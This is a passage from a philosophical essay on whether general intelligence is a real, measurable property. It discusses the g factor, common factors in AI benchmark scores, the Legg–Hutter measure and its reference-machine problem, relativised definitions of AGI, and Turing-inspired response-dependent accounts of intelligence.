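or 55 percent of the variation. With ten unrelated tests it would capture only 10 percent. On real tests of people, the figure is typically between 40 and 60 percent.

Realists also point out that when psychologists built different sets of tests independently, the *g* scores from one set correlated at above 0.95 with those from another. If a mercury thermometer and an electronic one agreed that closely, we would conclude that both were measuring temperature. *g* also predicts how people do at school and work, and even their health, which would be odd if it were only a by-product of how psychologists choose their questions.

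But all this evidence concerns differences between people, and a factor that describes differences need not be a mechanism inside each person. Expensive cars tend to accelerate faster, brake harder and corner better, so a factor analysis of road tests would find a strong general factor. The scores correlate because manufacturers who spend more on the engine also spend more on the brakes, not because each car contains a part that corresponds to the factor.

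Factor analysis would also miss a mechanism that everyone had to the same degree. Nearly all cars have four wheels, so the number of wheels can't explain why one car outperforms another. Similarly, even a superb general-purpose reasoning system would contribute nothing to *g* if it worked equally well in all humans.

Krakauer separates "psychometric *g*", the statistical pattern, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that causes it. Several theories accept the pattern but reject the single cause. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate simply because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. If a mind had 1,000 independent abilities and each test used a random 500 of them, any two tests would share about 250 abilities and correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests would produce the 55 percent calculated above, in the middle of the human range, even though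 the mind has no general ability.

According to process overlap theory, a more recent rival, different tests use some of the same mental processes, such as controlling attention. According to mutualism, abilities that start out separate strengthen each other as they develop. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes arithmetic problems easier to follow, and by adulthood the scores correlate.

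Each of these theories is a claim about what happens in people's heads, and evidence could refute it, so none of them makes intelligence a matter of opinion. But if any of them is right, we can't infer a single property from the correlations.

Even if researchers proved that *g* was a single capacity, they couldn't use it to determine which machines are general, because *g* ranks people against each other and has no threshold. Someone who scores in the bottom tenth on every test can still cook, gossip and find a way home when the trains stop running, and most people would count that as general intelligence in the sense that matters for AGI.

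### A common factor in AI benchmarks

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews the early work, including a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac that found a strong general factor. Newer studies have found one too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses standard benchmarks from a public leaderboard, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a later snapshot of the same leaderboard that includes tests of paid professional work. Krakauer uses a smaller set of well-known models and benchmarks. The methods differ slightly, so the percentages below are only roughly comparable.

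| Study | Systems | Tests | Share of variation on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, as reported by Kearns | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting each reasoning setting separately | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| People, typical range | Many samples | Many sets | 40–60% |

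The research group Epoch AI also found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that one dimension approximates the scores on 39 benchmarks well. In its data, two benchmarks from different categories typically have a correlation of 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for two from the same category.

Some of this agreement arises because newer AI models beat older ones at almost everything, just as schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to spell better because they are older. Epoch AI warns that this trend inflates correlations between benchmarks that cover a long period. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the main dimension's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu made a similar correction to a slightly different measure, the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common. That share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the uncertainty is wide enough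 that the true change could be zero. A strong common factor remains even after these corrections.

Researchers disagree about whether there are other factors beneath the general one. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found three factors in one set of models and eight in another, and the number depends partly on the rule used to decide which factors are real. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to studies that don't meet the conditions for factor analysis. One condition is that the tests are varied enough to cover most of intelligence.

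Zhu instead hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the rest. For the benchmarks of professional work, a single average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. The small advantage of using several factors reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

Epoch AI calls the second dimension in its data "Claudiness", after Anthropic's models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes it as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

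Krakauer thinks the common factor is breaking up as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among those released in or after September 2024. But the later figure comes from only four models, and when he added new models to the old ones instead of analysing them separately, the share stayed above 90 percent.

He also reports that after he removed the common factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce an average of about −0.25, because when five tests count almost equally toward the common factor, the parts of the scores left after removing it must nearly cancel out.

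*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) offers better evidence of a trade-off because it measures general capability on separate benchmarks. It mainly examines twelve tests of skills relevant to acting in the physical world. The main dimension of models' scores on these tests accounts for 55.2 percent of the variation and ranks models almost exactly as the general benchmarks do. But among equally capable models, those better at spatial reasoning from video tended to be somewhat worse at comparing several images. Alison Gopnik has remarked that mental abilities can interfere with each other, and this may also be true of machines.

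These findings give the realist some support. If abilities were entirely separate, we wouldn't expect a model that is unusually good at law to be unusually good at physics too. But the cause may be like the one in cars. A developer who spends more on chips and data improves most abilities at once, and in Kearns's own analysis the main factor rose with model size.

A strong common factor also doesn't show that any of the models is general. Correlations don't depend on the overall level of performance, so they would stay the same if every model's score on every benchmark were cut in half. An ability that all the models lack, such as folding a shirt, wouldn't show up in them either. The main dimension captures 90 percent of the variation in one group of models and about half in people, which means that the differences between those models are easier to summarise in one number. It doesn't mean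 that the models are more general than people.

### Whatever underlies human flexibility

A realist could argue from how words get their meaning instead of from test scores. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam argued that "water" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the stuff in our rivers and wells. People in 1700 were already talking about H₂O when they talked about water, though nobody knew it yet. A liquid on a distant planet that looked and tasted the same but had a different chemistry wouldn't be water. Philosophers call a category like this, which exists in nature before anyone defines it, a *natural kind*.

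"General intelligence" might work the same way. We point to familiar examples, such as people coping with problems they have never met, and use the phrase for whatever makes this possible. The definitions from OpenAI, ARC Prize and others would then be attempts to describe that thing, and all of them could be wrong, as "a clear liquid that falls from the sky" is wrong as a definition of water. Joscha Bach and Greg Brockman could be arguing about the same property despite describing it differently. A machine could do everything on OpenAI's list and still lack the property. Realism is most attractive in this form because it explains how there could be a fact about general intelligence that nobody has yet defined.

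The argument assumes that a single property underlies human flexibility, but one name can cover several things. "Jade", for example, turned out to name two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people had carved for centuries without noticing the difference. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, review work in several fields and suggest that intelligence may be a family of loosely related abilities. If they are right, "whatever underlies human flexibility" refers to a mix of abilities, and somebody has to decide how much of that mix a machine needs to count as general.

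Even if one thing did underlie human flexibility, we would have to choose a level at which to describe it, and pointing to people as an example doesn't tell us which to choose. At one level it is a network of living neurons, which no computer has. At another, it might be a method of learning from a few examples, which engineers might reproduce. At a third, it is a capacity to use information to achieve goals, which Astra arguably has already.

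Some words, such as "clock", refer to what a thing does rather than what it is made of. A quartz watch and a grandfather clock are both clocks, though they have almost no parts in common. Chen and his co-authors, who think that a mind needn't work like a brain, treat intelligence more like a clock. Tim Maudlin was treating it more like water, which is defined by what it is made of, when he said that a computer's answers alone could never show it was intelligent.

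Future discoveries could strengthen the realist's case. Suppose researchers found the same computational process in people, crows and the most adaptable machines, and found that every system without it failed on new problems. We would then have an excellent reason to reserve the term "general intelligence" for systems with that process, just as finding the parasite gave doctors a reason to reserve "malaria" for infections with it. Nobody has found such a process so far.

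Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its average performance over tasks drawn from some environment. They think AI researchers don't need what they call realism, which adds the assumption that a hidden quantity inside the model produces the scores. They illustrate the difference with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first engineer trains hers only on handball and badminton, so it fails at polo. The second looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence", but no single quantity fits the conflicting demands of the three games. The third tries to raise average performance across all the games, and succeeds.

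This doesn't refute realism, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate how each robot turns out. They also describe the successful robot as having learned "a representation that transfers flexibly across all tasks", which sounds much like the hidden quantity they say it doesn't need. They are more convincing when they say that we can measure how broad a system is without knowing what makes it broad, just as doctors could count fevers before they knew about parasites. But an average depends on which tasks it includes and how often each one comes up, so generality in this sense isn't a property of the model alone.

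They also point out that, of two models with the same average, one may fail only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones. They therefore add a measure of how closely a model's successes cluster by difficulty. This requires ranking the tasks by difficulty, but *Humanity's First Exam* showed that different tasks are hard for people and for machines.

### A definition without people in it

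All these arguments start from human beings, whether from their test scores or from their flexibility. Shane Legg, who had suggested the "general" in AGI, tried with Marcus Hutter to define intelligence without them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared many informal definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

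Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Its symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent. All that matters is the rule by which it chooses its next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be chess, or a game of guessing how many heads will come up when two coins land. Σ means that we add up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate.
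- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, called the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
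- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

The formula needs the weights because of the "no free lunch" theorems mentioned earlier. If all possible problems count equally, even an excellent forecasting program does no better on average than one that always makes the same guess. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three 0s and 1s. If a program has to predict the third digit of each from the first two, it will be right exactly four times whatever rule it follows, because each opening pair is followed once by 0 and once by 1.

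Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by giving more weight to simple environments, where patterns tend to continue. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and note that IQ tests rely on it too. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

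The measure produces sensible results in clear cases. Deep Blue scores close to zero because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A crude program that remembers which actions earned rewards would score higher, since it can do something useful in almost any environment. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, scores highest. It considers every hypothesis that a computer could represent, and no real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter aren't sure how well a human would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. A realist can count this uncertainty in the measure's favour, since a measure designed to rank humans highly wouldn't leave their score in doubt.

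No program can calculate K for every environment, so we can only estimate an agent's score. A realist can accept this too, because a quantity can exist even if we can't measure it exactly. A bigger difficulty for anyone who wants a verdict is that Υ is a matter of degree, so someone would have to choose a threshold for calling an agent generally intelligent.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A calculation that takes one line in a statistics package may take a page in another language. Reference machines are universal, so any of them can run any program, if necessary by first loading a translator. Switching machines can therefore change K by at most the length of the translator. Mathematicians can often ignore a fixed difference like this, but K is an exponent in the formula for an environment's weight, so a 20-bit translator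 can change that weight by a factor of about a million.

Legg and Hutter (2007) knew that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent ones as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that any behaviour a computer program could produce, including doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as we like on some reference machine.

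A simplified version shows how this can happen. We design a machine on which the shortest programs describe a world that gives full reward to an agent that does nothing and no reward to one that acts, and we give this world 99 percent of the total weight. All other environments share the remaining 1 percent. An idle agent then scores at least 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Leike and Hutter's general proof uses a subtler world, which behaves normally while the agent follows the favoured behaviour and permanently stops all rewards the first time the agent does anything else.

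The same trick in reverse can give a low score to AIXI, the agent that the measure was supposed to place at the top. If we give 99 percent of the weight to a world that punishes AIXI's opening move and rewards any other, AIXI scores at most 0.01, which puts it close to the bottom.

One objection is that nobody would use such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but they report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010. He imagined universal machines imitating one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and asked which machines would come up most often in the long run. He found that the frequencies never stabilize, so the question has no answer.

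We could instead require short translators, in both directions, between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter answer that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. The requirement would also allow some rigged machines. The one that rewards idleness needs only about seven extra bits to run ordinary programs, since 1 percent is a little more than 1/2⁷. In the other direction, an ordinary machine needs only a short translator to imitate it, because "do nothing" is short to describe.

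A more practical approach is to try many ordinary machines and see whether the ranking changes. If one agent beats another on every programming language that engineers actually use, it hardly matters that some contrived language reverses the result. Some comparisons may well be this robust, as Legg and Hutter expected. But "ordinary" means ordinary for us, so this approach wouldn't give a realist a measure free of human choices.

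Finding a natural machine wouldn't fully fix the measure. It gives most of its weight to environments that short programs can describe, and a program that simulated a kitchen or a law firm would be enormous. An agent could therefore score very well and be useless at most of what people do. Leike and Hutter also note that an agent could come as close as we like to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's early moves in a stored table. Like Maudlin's table of conversations, this agent would do well without working out any of its moves.

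Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, blames these troubles on treating intelligence as a property of software. Software acts only through hardware, and its environment determines whether it succeeds, so changing either can turn success into failure even if the program stays the same. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a good example, since only the software around the model differed.

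Bennett therefore assigns intelligence to the whole system, and calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more. This comparison needs no weights, but it can't rank two systems when each can complete a task the other can't, as is usually the case with people and machines.

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to treat each environment as a voter that prefers whichever agent earns more reward in it, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) does. A single environment can't settle which agent is more intelligent, because for any agent there is another that ignores its surroundings but happens to make the same moves and so earns the same reward. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that, with any finite number of voters, any voting rule with a few reasonable features lets one voter decide everything.

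Alexander avoids this by using infinitely many voters, which allows rules without a dictator, though nobody can write one down explicitly. The winner also depends on which environments vote and which groups of them count as a majority, so the problem of choosing weights remains in another form.

### How the weights decide a ranking

The same problem arises without infinite sums. Suppose we test two systems on three kinds of task:

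| | Language | Mathematics | Manual work | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| System B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

B is ahead if all three count equally, and A is ahead if language and mathematics each count twice as much as manual work. If language and mathematics have the same weight, B leads only when manual work counts for more than about 32 percent of the total. Equal weights give manual work 33 percent, just enough to put B ahead. Equal weighting isn't clearly neutral, because it depends on how we divide up the tasks. If we split "language" into reading and writing, and A and B each score the same on both as they did on language, equal weights put A ahead.

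An average is also only one way to combine the scores. Someone who thinks a general system must score at least 0.5 on everything would accept B and reject A whatever the weights, because A scores 0.20 on manual work.

The ranking of real models also changes from task to task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rates every model on a single scale but acknowledges that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images. Claude Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, but Astra answers the easy visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam* more reliably. Which model is more general depends partly on how much weight each kind of task gets, and any weighting is partly arbitrary, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel also hold.

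But a third system that scored 0.96, 0.92 and 0.95 would beat both A and B under any weighting. Only changing the tasks or the scores could reverse that result.

### Stating the tasks and resources

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that the sentence "this system is AGI" is undefined until the speaker specifies the tasks, their weighting, the scoring method and the budget. He writes a complete claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is the set of tasks, μ is the probability of drawing each task, Π is the scoring method, and B is the budget of time, memory, data and tools. In Legg and Hutter's formula, μ instead stands for an environment. To meet Majumdar's breadth requirement, a system must succeed on a randomly drawn task with at least some stated probability. Eight other requirements cover abilities such as learning within a task, transferring skills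 to new tasks and judging its own chances of success.

His proof that generality depends on the weighting is correct but uses extreme cases. It puts all the weight first on a task the system can do, then on one it can't. By that method, Deep Blue would be general in a world that contained only chess, which isn't what anyone means by "general". Systems A and B are a better example because both weightings in the table cover all three kinds of task.

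Majumdar is right that claims such as Brockman's and Huang's are incomplete, but "undefined" is too strong. We can call a skyscraper tall without naming a comparison group, because it is tall compared with anything we might have in mind. Similarly, we can say without listing any tasks that Deep Blue isn't general, because it would fail on every broad set of tasks anyone would propose. The missing details matter when a system passes under some reasonable choices and fails under others, as Astra does.

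He also proves that if an opponent chooses the weights, the system's overall score equals its score on its worst task, which is 0.20 for A and 0.50 for B. Any person would also score badly, since everyone is very bad at some task. This rules out a system that is generally intelligent under every possible weighting, but not one that is generally intelligent under a wide range of sensible weightings.

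He also concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the weighting can make a system lose its status as an AGI. His proof shows something weaker, because it needs a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. A small change can reverse the verdict only when the system's failure rate is already close to that limit. Suppose we allow a system to fail on 5 percent of tasks, weighted by how likely each is to come up, and it fails on 2 percent. If we move 1 percent of the total weight to other tasks, the failure rate can rise to 3 percent at most, and the system still passes.

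Majumdar presents a theorem that no computer program can certify AGI. It relies on a result by the logician Henry Rice, which extends Turing's proof about whether programs stop. Rice showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Majumdar applies this to the property of being AGI and concludes that no procedure can sort all possible programs into those that are AGI and those that aren't. An AI therefore can't contain such a procedure for checking itself and its successors.

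We can still gather ordinary evidence about one system. Despite Turing's result, we know that a program that prints "hello" and then ends will halt. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of tasks with a time limit for each, because we can run the program on every task and cut it off when its time is up. Majumdar's definition includes a time budget, so we can check many of the claims it covers in this way.

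If the list is too long to test in full, we can test a sample. Suppose a system fails on 20 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random according to the stated weights. Its true failure rate is then very probably between 1 and 3 percent, well within a limit of 5 percent. Majumdar proves that no finite sample can give a reliable verdict for all possible weightings at once, but a sample can give one for a single specified weighting.

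General intelligence, on this account, is a *relational property*, one that a thing has only relative to something else. Toxicity is also relational. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but, in normal amounts, harmless to people, and neither fact is a matter of opinion. Leike and Hutter call the Legg–Hutter measure "highly subjective", but they prove only that it depends on the reference machine. Once we fix the machine, an agent's score is a mathematical fact, whether or not anyone calculates it.

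A's score of 0.78 stays the same whether observers find A impressive or dull, so the weighting example does not imply that generality depends on how suitable judges react, as some philosophers say colour does. People can still disagree, for good or bad reasons, about which tasks should count. But if two people agree on the tasks, the weights, the threshold and the resources but disagree about whether Astra passes, one of them is wrong.

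## General intelligence as a judgement that depends on the judge

In 1948 Alan Turing wrote a report, "Intelligent Machinery", for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we feel "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them had worked out its rules.

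Turing illustrated this with an experiment. A rather poor chess player plays someone in another room, who is either another poor player or a person acting as a "paper machine" by working out each move from written instructions. Turing had tried something similar, and reported that the first player may find it hard to tell which opponent they are facing. This experiment was the first version of his imitation game.

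This goes further than dependence on task weightings. If Turing was describing what intelligence is, and not just how people come to believe a machine has it, then the audience's reaction partly determines whether a machine is intelligent.

### Intelligence as a response-dependent concept

A concept is *response-dependent* if whether it applies to something depends partly on how suitable observers react to that thing. Some philosophers think colour is response-dependent. In a simple version of their theory, something is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. A ripe tomato reflects the same wavelengths whoever is looking, but on this view those wavelengths count as red because of how they look to us.

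In *Rethinking Turing’s test and the philosophical implications*, Diane Proudfoot (2020) reads Turing as treating intelligence the same way. In her view, our reaction to an intelligent thing is part of the concept of intelligence, not merely a clue that it is present.

Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*, rejects more modest readings of Turing. He might have meant only that every judgement needs a judge, but that is equally true of judging something to be heavy, so he would have had no reason to single out intelligence. Or he might have been warning against prejudice, as Peter Millican and Bernardo Gonçalves suggest. Proudfoot replies that Turing used a different phrase, "purely emotional", for objections to thinking machines that no argument could overcome. She adds that a machine does well in his game by getting an observer to imagine intelligence in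 it, which would be odd if he thought that reaction was a mistake.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three explanations of why Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about the game. Behaviourists hold that thinking is just behaving as if you think. On the inductive view, success in the game is evidence about what goes on inside the machine. The third explanation is Proudfoot's, and the design of the game supports it. If Turing had cared only about behaviour, he could have given the machine a list of problems, but he proposed measuring how often it fooled people.

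Turing treated free will similarly, but even on Proudfoot's reading he did not count every reaction. When critics said that a computer could never originate anything, he answered that machines often surprised him, though he admitted that some of these surprises only showed that he had calculated carelessly. He gave more weight to a teacher's surprise when a machine that had learned from examples did something interesting that nobody had taught it.

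### The criterion and its parts

Proudfoot's version of Turing's criterion is that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. Each qualification has a purpose:

- "In the actual world" excludes machines that could exist only in imagination, such as the giant look-up table. In a 1952 radio discussion the mathematician Max Newman said that a program that analysed every possible game of chess would take thousands of millions of years, and Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty.
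- "Unrestricted" means that the interrogator can raise almost any subject. The 1948 game involved only chess, which makes it a much easier test.
- "Average" excludes experts on machines. Turing thought that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they dismiss what it does as "unimaginative donkey-work".

The machine's pass mark comes from another game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. If he fools interrogators 30 percent of the time, the machine has to fool them at least as often. Interrogators question the machine and a human rival in parallel without seeing either, so the machine's looks can't affect their judgement. An interrogator who tends to see minds everywhere will see one in both contestants, so this tendency doesn't favour the machine.

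Under Turing's criterion, passing his test is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since he accepted that an intelligent machine might play badly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science holds that no reported test has met all his specifications. In the experiments where judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, they conversed with a person and the machine in parallel, as he specified, but there was no game in which a man imitates a woman to set the pass mark. Still, few men would fool judges that often, so anyone who accepts the criterion should probably accept that GPT-4.5 is intelligent, unless they insist on longer conversations.

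Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the criterion, since Benjamin Bergen concluded from the same results that the game increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems. An obviously nonhuman machine might seem brilliant to interrogators but never convince any of them that it was human.

### Subjectivity and social consensus

Gonçalves objects that a criterion based on reactions is subjective. In his view, an objective decision depends only on a thing's own properties, as a scientific instrument measures them. Proudfoot accepts that her criterion doesn't describe something independent of minds, but denies that judgements made with it have to be biased or arbitrary.

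In his 1995 book *The Construction of Social Reality*, quoted in the blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), John Searle drew a distinction that helps her here. A pain exists only if someone feels it, yet whether a patient has backache is a matter of fact. Mountains exist whether or not anyone sees them, but whether Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney depends on people's attitudes. Like pain, intelligence could depend on minds and people could still be right or wrong about it.

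Proudfoot follows the philosopher Ian Hacking, who suggested looking for particular faults, such as ignoring evidence, instead of arguing about the word "objective". Gonçalves names three faults. He says that engineers can't learn how to build an intelligent machine from interrogators' reactions, that the criterion encourages them to build one that merely deceives, and that programs with canned replies would do well. Proudfoot reasonably answers that engineers need a way to know when they have succeeded, even if it doesn't help them do so. She also sees no reason to think that a machine built only to deceive would do better than others. This is less convincing, because GPT-4.5 fooled judges about twice as often when the researchers told it to play a character.

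Shlomo Danziger proposes a more social reading, in which a machine is intelligent if society comes to see it as intelligent. But in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing called it "absurd" to look for the answer in a Gallup poll. Proudfoot adds that Turing expected people to watch a machine do something impressive and then refuse to call it thinking, so he could hardly have been counting on the game to change their minds. Her view differs from Danziger's as a blind tasting differs from a survey about which wines are best. Both rely on people's reactions, but the survey also picks up reputation, price and what respondents have heard from friends.

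### Does the reaction decide, or only point?

Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, but distinguishes two ways to understand this. On the *transparency* model, being red is nothing more than looking red to the right people in the right light. On the *reference-fixing* model, reactions only pick something out, and its underlying nature determines what else belongs in the category, just as being H₂O determines what counts as water. Wheeler thinks the underlying nature of intelligence would be some kind of computation, which brains and chips might share.

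He argues that Proudfoot is committed to the transparency model, because she holds that no inner computation could make a machine intelligent by itself. One of the difficulties he raises for that model concerns an AI expert who understands a program and so denies that it is intelligent. Turing would presumably say that the expert is wrong. On the transparency model, she is wrong only because she disagrees with people who know less than she does, whereas on the reference-fixing model she is wrong because the machine performs the right kind of computation, whatever she feels about it.

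Wheeler also sees a risk of circularity. We can explain redness through sensations of red without assuming that anything is already red. But judging that a machine is intelligent itself requires intelligence, so the explanation seems to rely on the thing it is meant to explain. Proudfoot could partly answer this by pointing out that we don't need a theory of intelligence to count how often adults with no expertise in AI mistake a machine for a person.

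The reference-fixing model also lets us withdraw the label "intelligent" from a machine that has passed the test if we later find the wrong kind of process inside, just as a prospector stops calling his find gold when he learns it is pyrite. On the transparency model, a machine that passes is intelligent whatever we find inside.

Wheeler's version fits ordinary practice better, but the judge matters much less in it. It is close to the realist's argument about water, with Turing's game used to pick out the samples, and it has the same weakness. If several unrelated processes can produce a convincing conversation, the samples share no single underlying nature. Proudfoot wrote in 2022 that she would answer Wheeler in a later paper.

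### Searle's intrinsic features

Searle also gave observers a role, but only in the case of machines. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he contrasts a thing's intrinsic features with those it has only relative to an observer. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the first kind as existing "regardless of what we think". Hearts pump blood and leaves photosynthesise even if nobody notices. Searle argues that computation is observer-relative, because a chip contains voltages that somebody has to treat as 0s and 1s. On the standard definition of computation, he says, even the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. He grants that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he thinks people would still be assigning the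 symbols.

According to the philosopher Preston, Searle concluded from this that computation, which depends on an observer, can never be enough to produce a thought, because what a thought is about is an intrinsic feature of it. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes Searle as writing that superintelligent computers would have, "literally speaking, no intelligence". Searle therefore did not think that intelligence in general depends on a judge. For him, a woman who adds two and two in her head is really calculating, whoever is watching, while her pocket calculator does so only under our interpretation. On Proudfoot's account, the right reaction from the right people is enough to show that a computer is intelligent, whereas for Searle no reaction could be enough.

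One of Searle's own examples weakens his argument. He points out that we define carburettors by their physical effects, which is why nobody claims they can build one out of pigeons. But we can define intelligence by its effects too, such as the ability to achieve goals. If Astra lays out a circuit board that works, current flows through it whether or not anyone interprets Astra's voltages as symbols. Searle could reply that the goal is ours and not Astra's. That may be true, but it makes only the goal observer-relative, and Astra's ability to reach it would still be a physical fact.

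### An appraisal as well as a description

Some words describe and evaluate at once. If we call a prison guard cruel, we are saying he makes people suffer and also condemning him for it. Philosophers call such concepts *thick*, in contrast to thin ones like "good", which convey little about what a thing is like. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, treats "intelligent" as a thick evaluation of how a system behaves in a particular situation, not as a property the system keeps from one situation to another.

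An appraisal need not depend on anyone's reaction. A driving examiner appraises a learner's parking, but the car is either within the lines or outside them, and an examiner in a bad mood can misjudge it. Someone could therefore agree with Klotz that "intelligent" is partly a term of praise and still reject Proudfoot's account.

Klotz starts from the thick view to argue that general intelligence may have little survival value. Horseshoe crabs lack general intelligence, yet their lineage has lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. This argument fits awkwardly with the thick view, because Klotz credits people with general intelligence while doubting that it is good for them. He could answer that the praise is for how well we handle particular situations, not how long our species will last. But it is harder to see what makes such intelligence *general*. Klotz says he means "domain-general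 cognitive flexibility", which sounds very much like something people carry between situations.

### Beauty and horsepower

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a note for clients of the research company Gartner, Philip Walsh (2024) compares calling a machine intelligent to calling an artwork beautiful, and contrasts both with checking an engine's horsepower. He argues that intelligence, like beauty, is inseparable from its historical, cultural and social context.

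Being shaped by culture doesn't distinguish beauty from horsepower. James Watt popularised horsepower in the eighteenth century to sell steam engines to people who used horses. That history explains why we measure engines this way, but it doesn't affect whether a particular engine produces 50 horsepower. Similarly, culture may explain why OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic value without making it a matter of taste whether Astra meets that definition.

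We also use the words "beautiful" and "intelligent" differently. People are reluctant to call a painting beautiful if they have only read about it, but they can conclude from an engineer's record that she is intelligent without meeting her. If we call her intelligent, we also expect her to cope with problems she hasn't yet seen, whereas we predict nothing about what a painting will do by calling it beautiful.

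The comparison works better for our first impressions of what AI produces. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, argue that we judge AI-generated work the way we judge art. They add that the way people interpret art in museums isn't innate, but developed over time through disciplines such as art history and criticism. If they are right, Turing's word "training" applies to much more than technical knowledge, since someone's reaction to a machine's poem depends on how they learned to read poems. But trained judgement can be better or worse, though the phrase "in the eye of the beholder" tends to suggest otherwise. A reaction to one poem is also weak evidence about whether the machine that wrote it can do other tasks, such as accounting.

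### When the judges change

Turing's remarks also suggest an argument against making intelligence depend on reactions:

1. A machine is intelligent only if it strikes suitable judges as intelligent.
2. As judges get used to a machine or learn how it works, it may stop striking them that way.
3. So a machine could stop being intelligent although nothing about it had changed.

The second premise resembles the AI effect, but people can also become more willing to call machines intelligent. *Computational Modeling and Consciousness 5* (2023), a blog post about modelling the mind, notes that many more people now accept that computers can be intelligent than did in 1950, and adds that the opposite reaction is also possible. So a program that was switched off decades ago might have become intelligent since then, only because people's reactions changed.

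A defender of this view could accept that a system can stop being intelligent without itself changing, just as a woman becomes a widow the moment her husband dies, even if she is on another continent and feels no different. But we also use intelligence to explain what things do. If Astra laid out a circuit board on Monday because it was intelligent, and does the same job equally well on Friday after its users have grown bored with it, the explanation should be the same on both days.

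Proudfoot's criterion technically avoids the argument by making a judge's reaction sufficient but not necessary for intelligence, so a machine that has passed once doesn't lose the label by failing later. But if the machine is still intelligent after people stop reacting to it, something other than their current reaction must make it so, and the criterion doesn't specify what.

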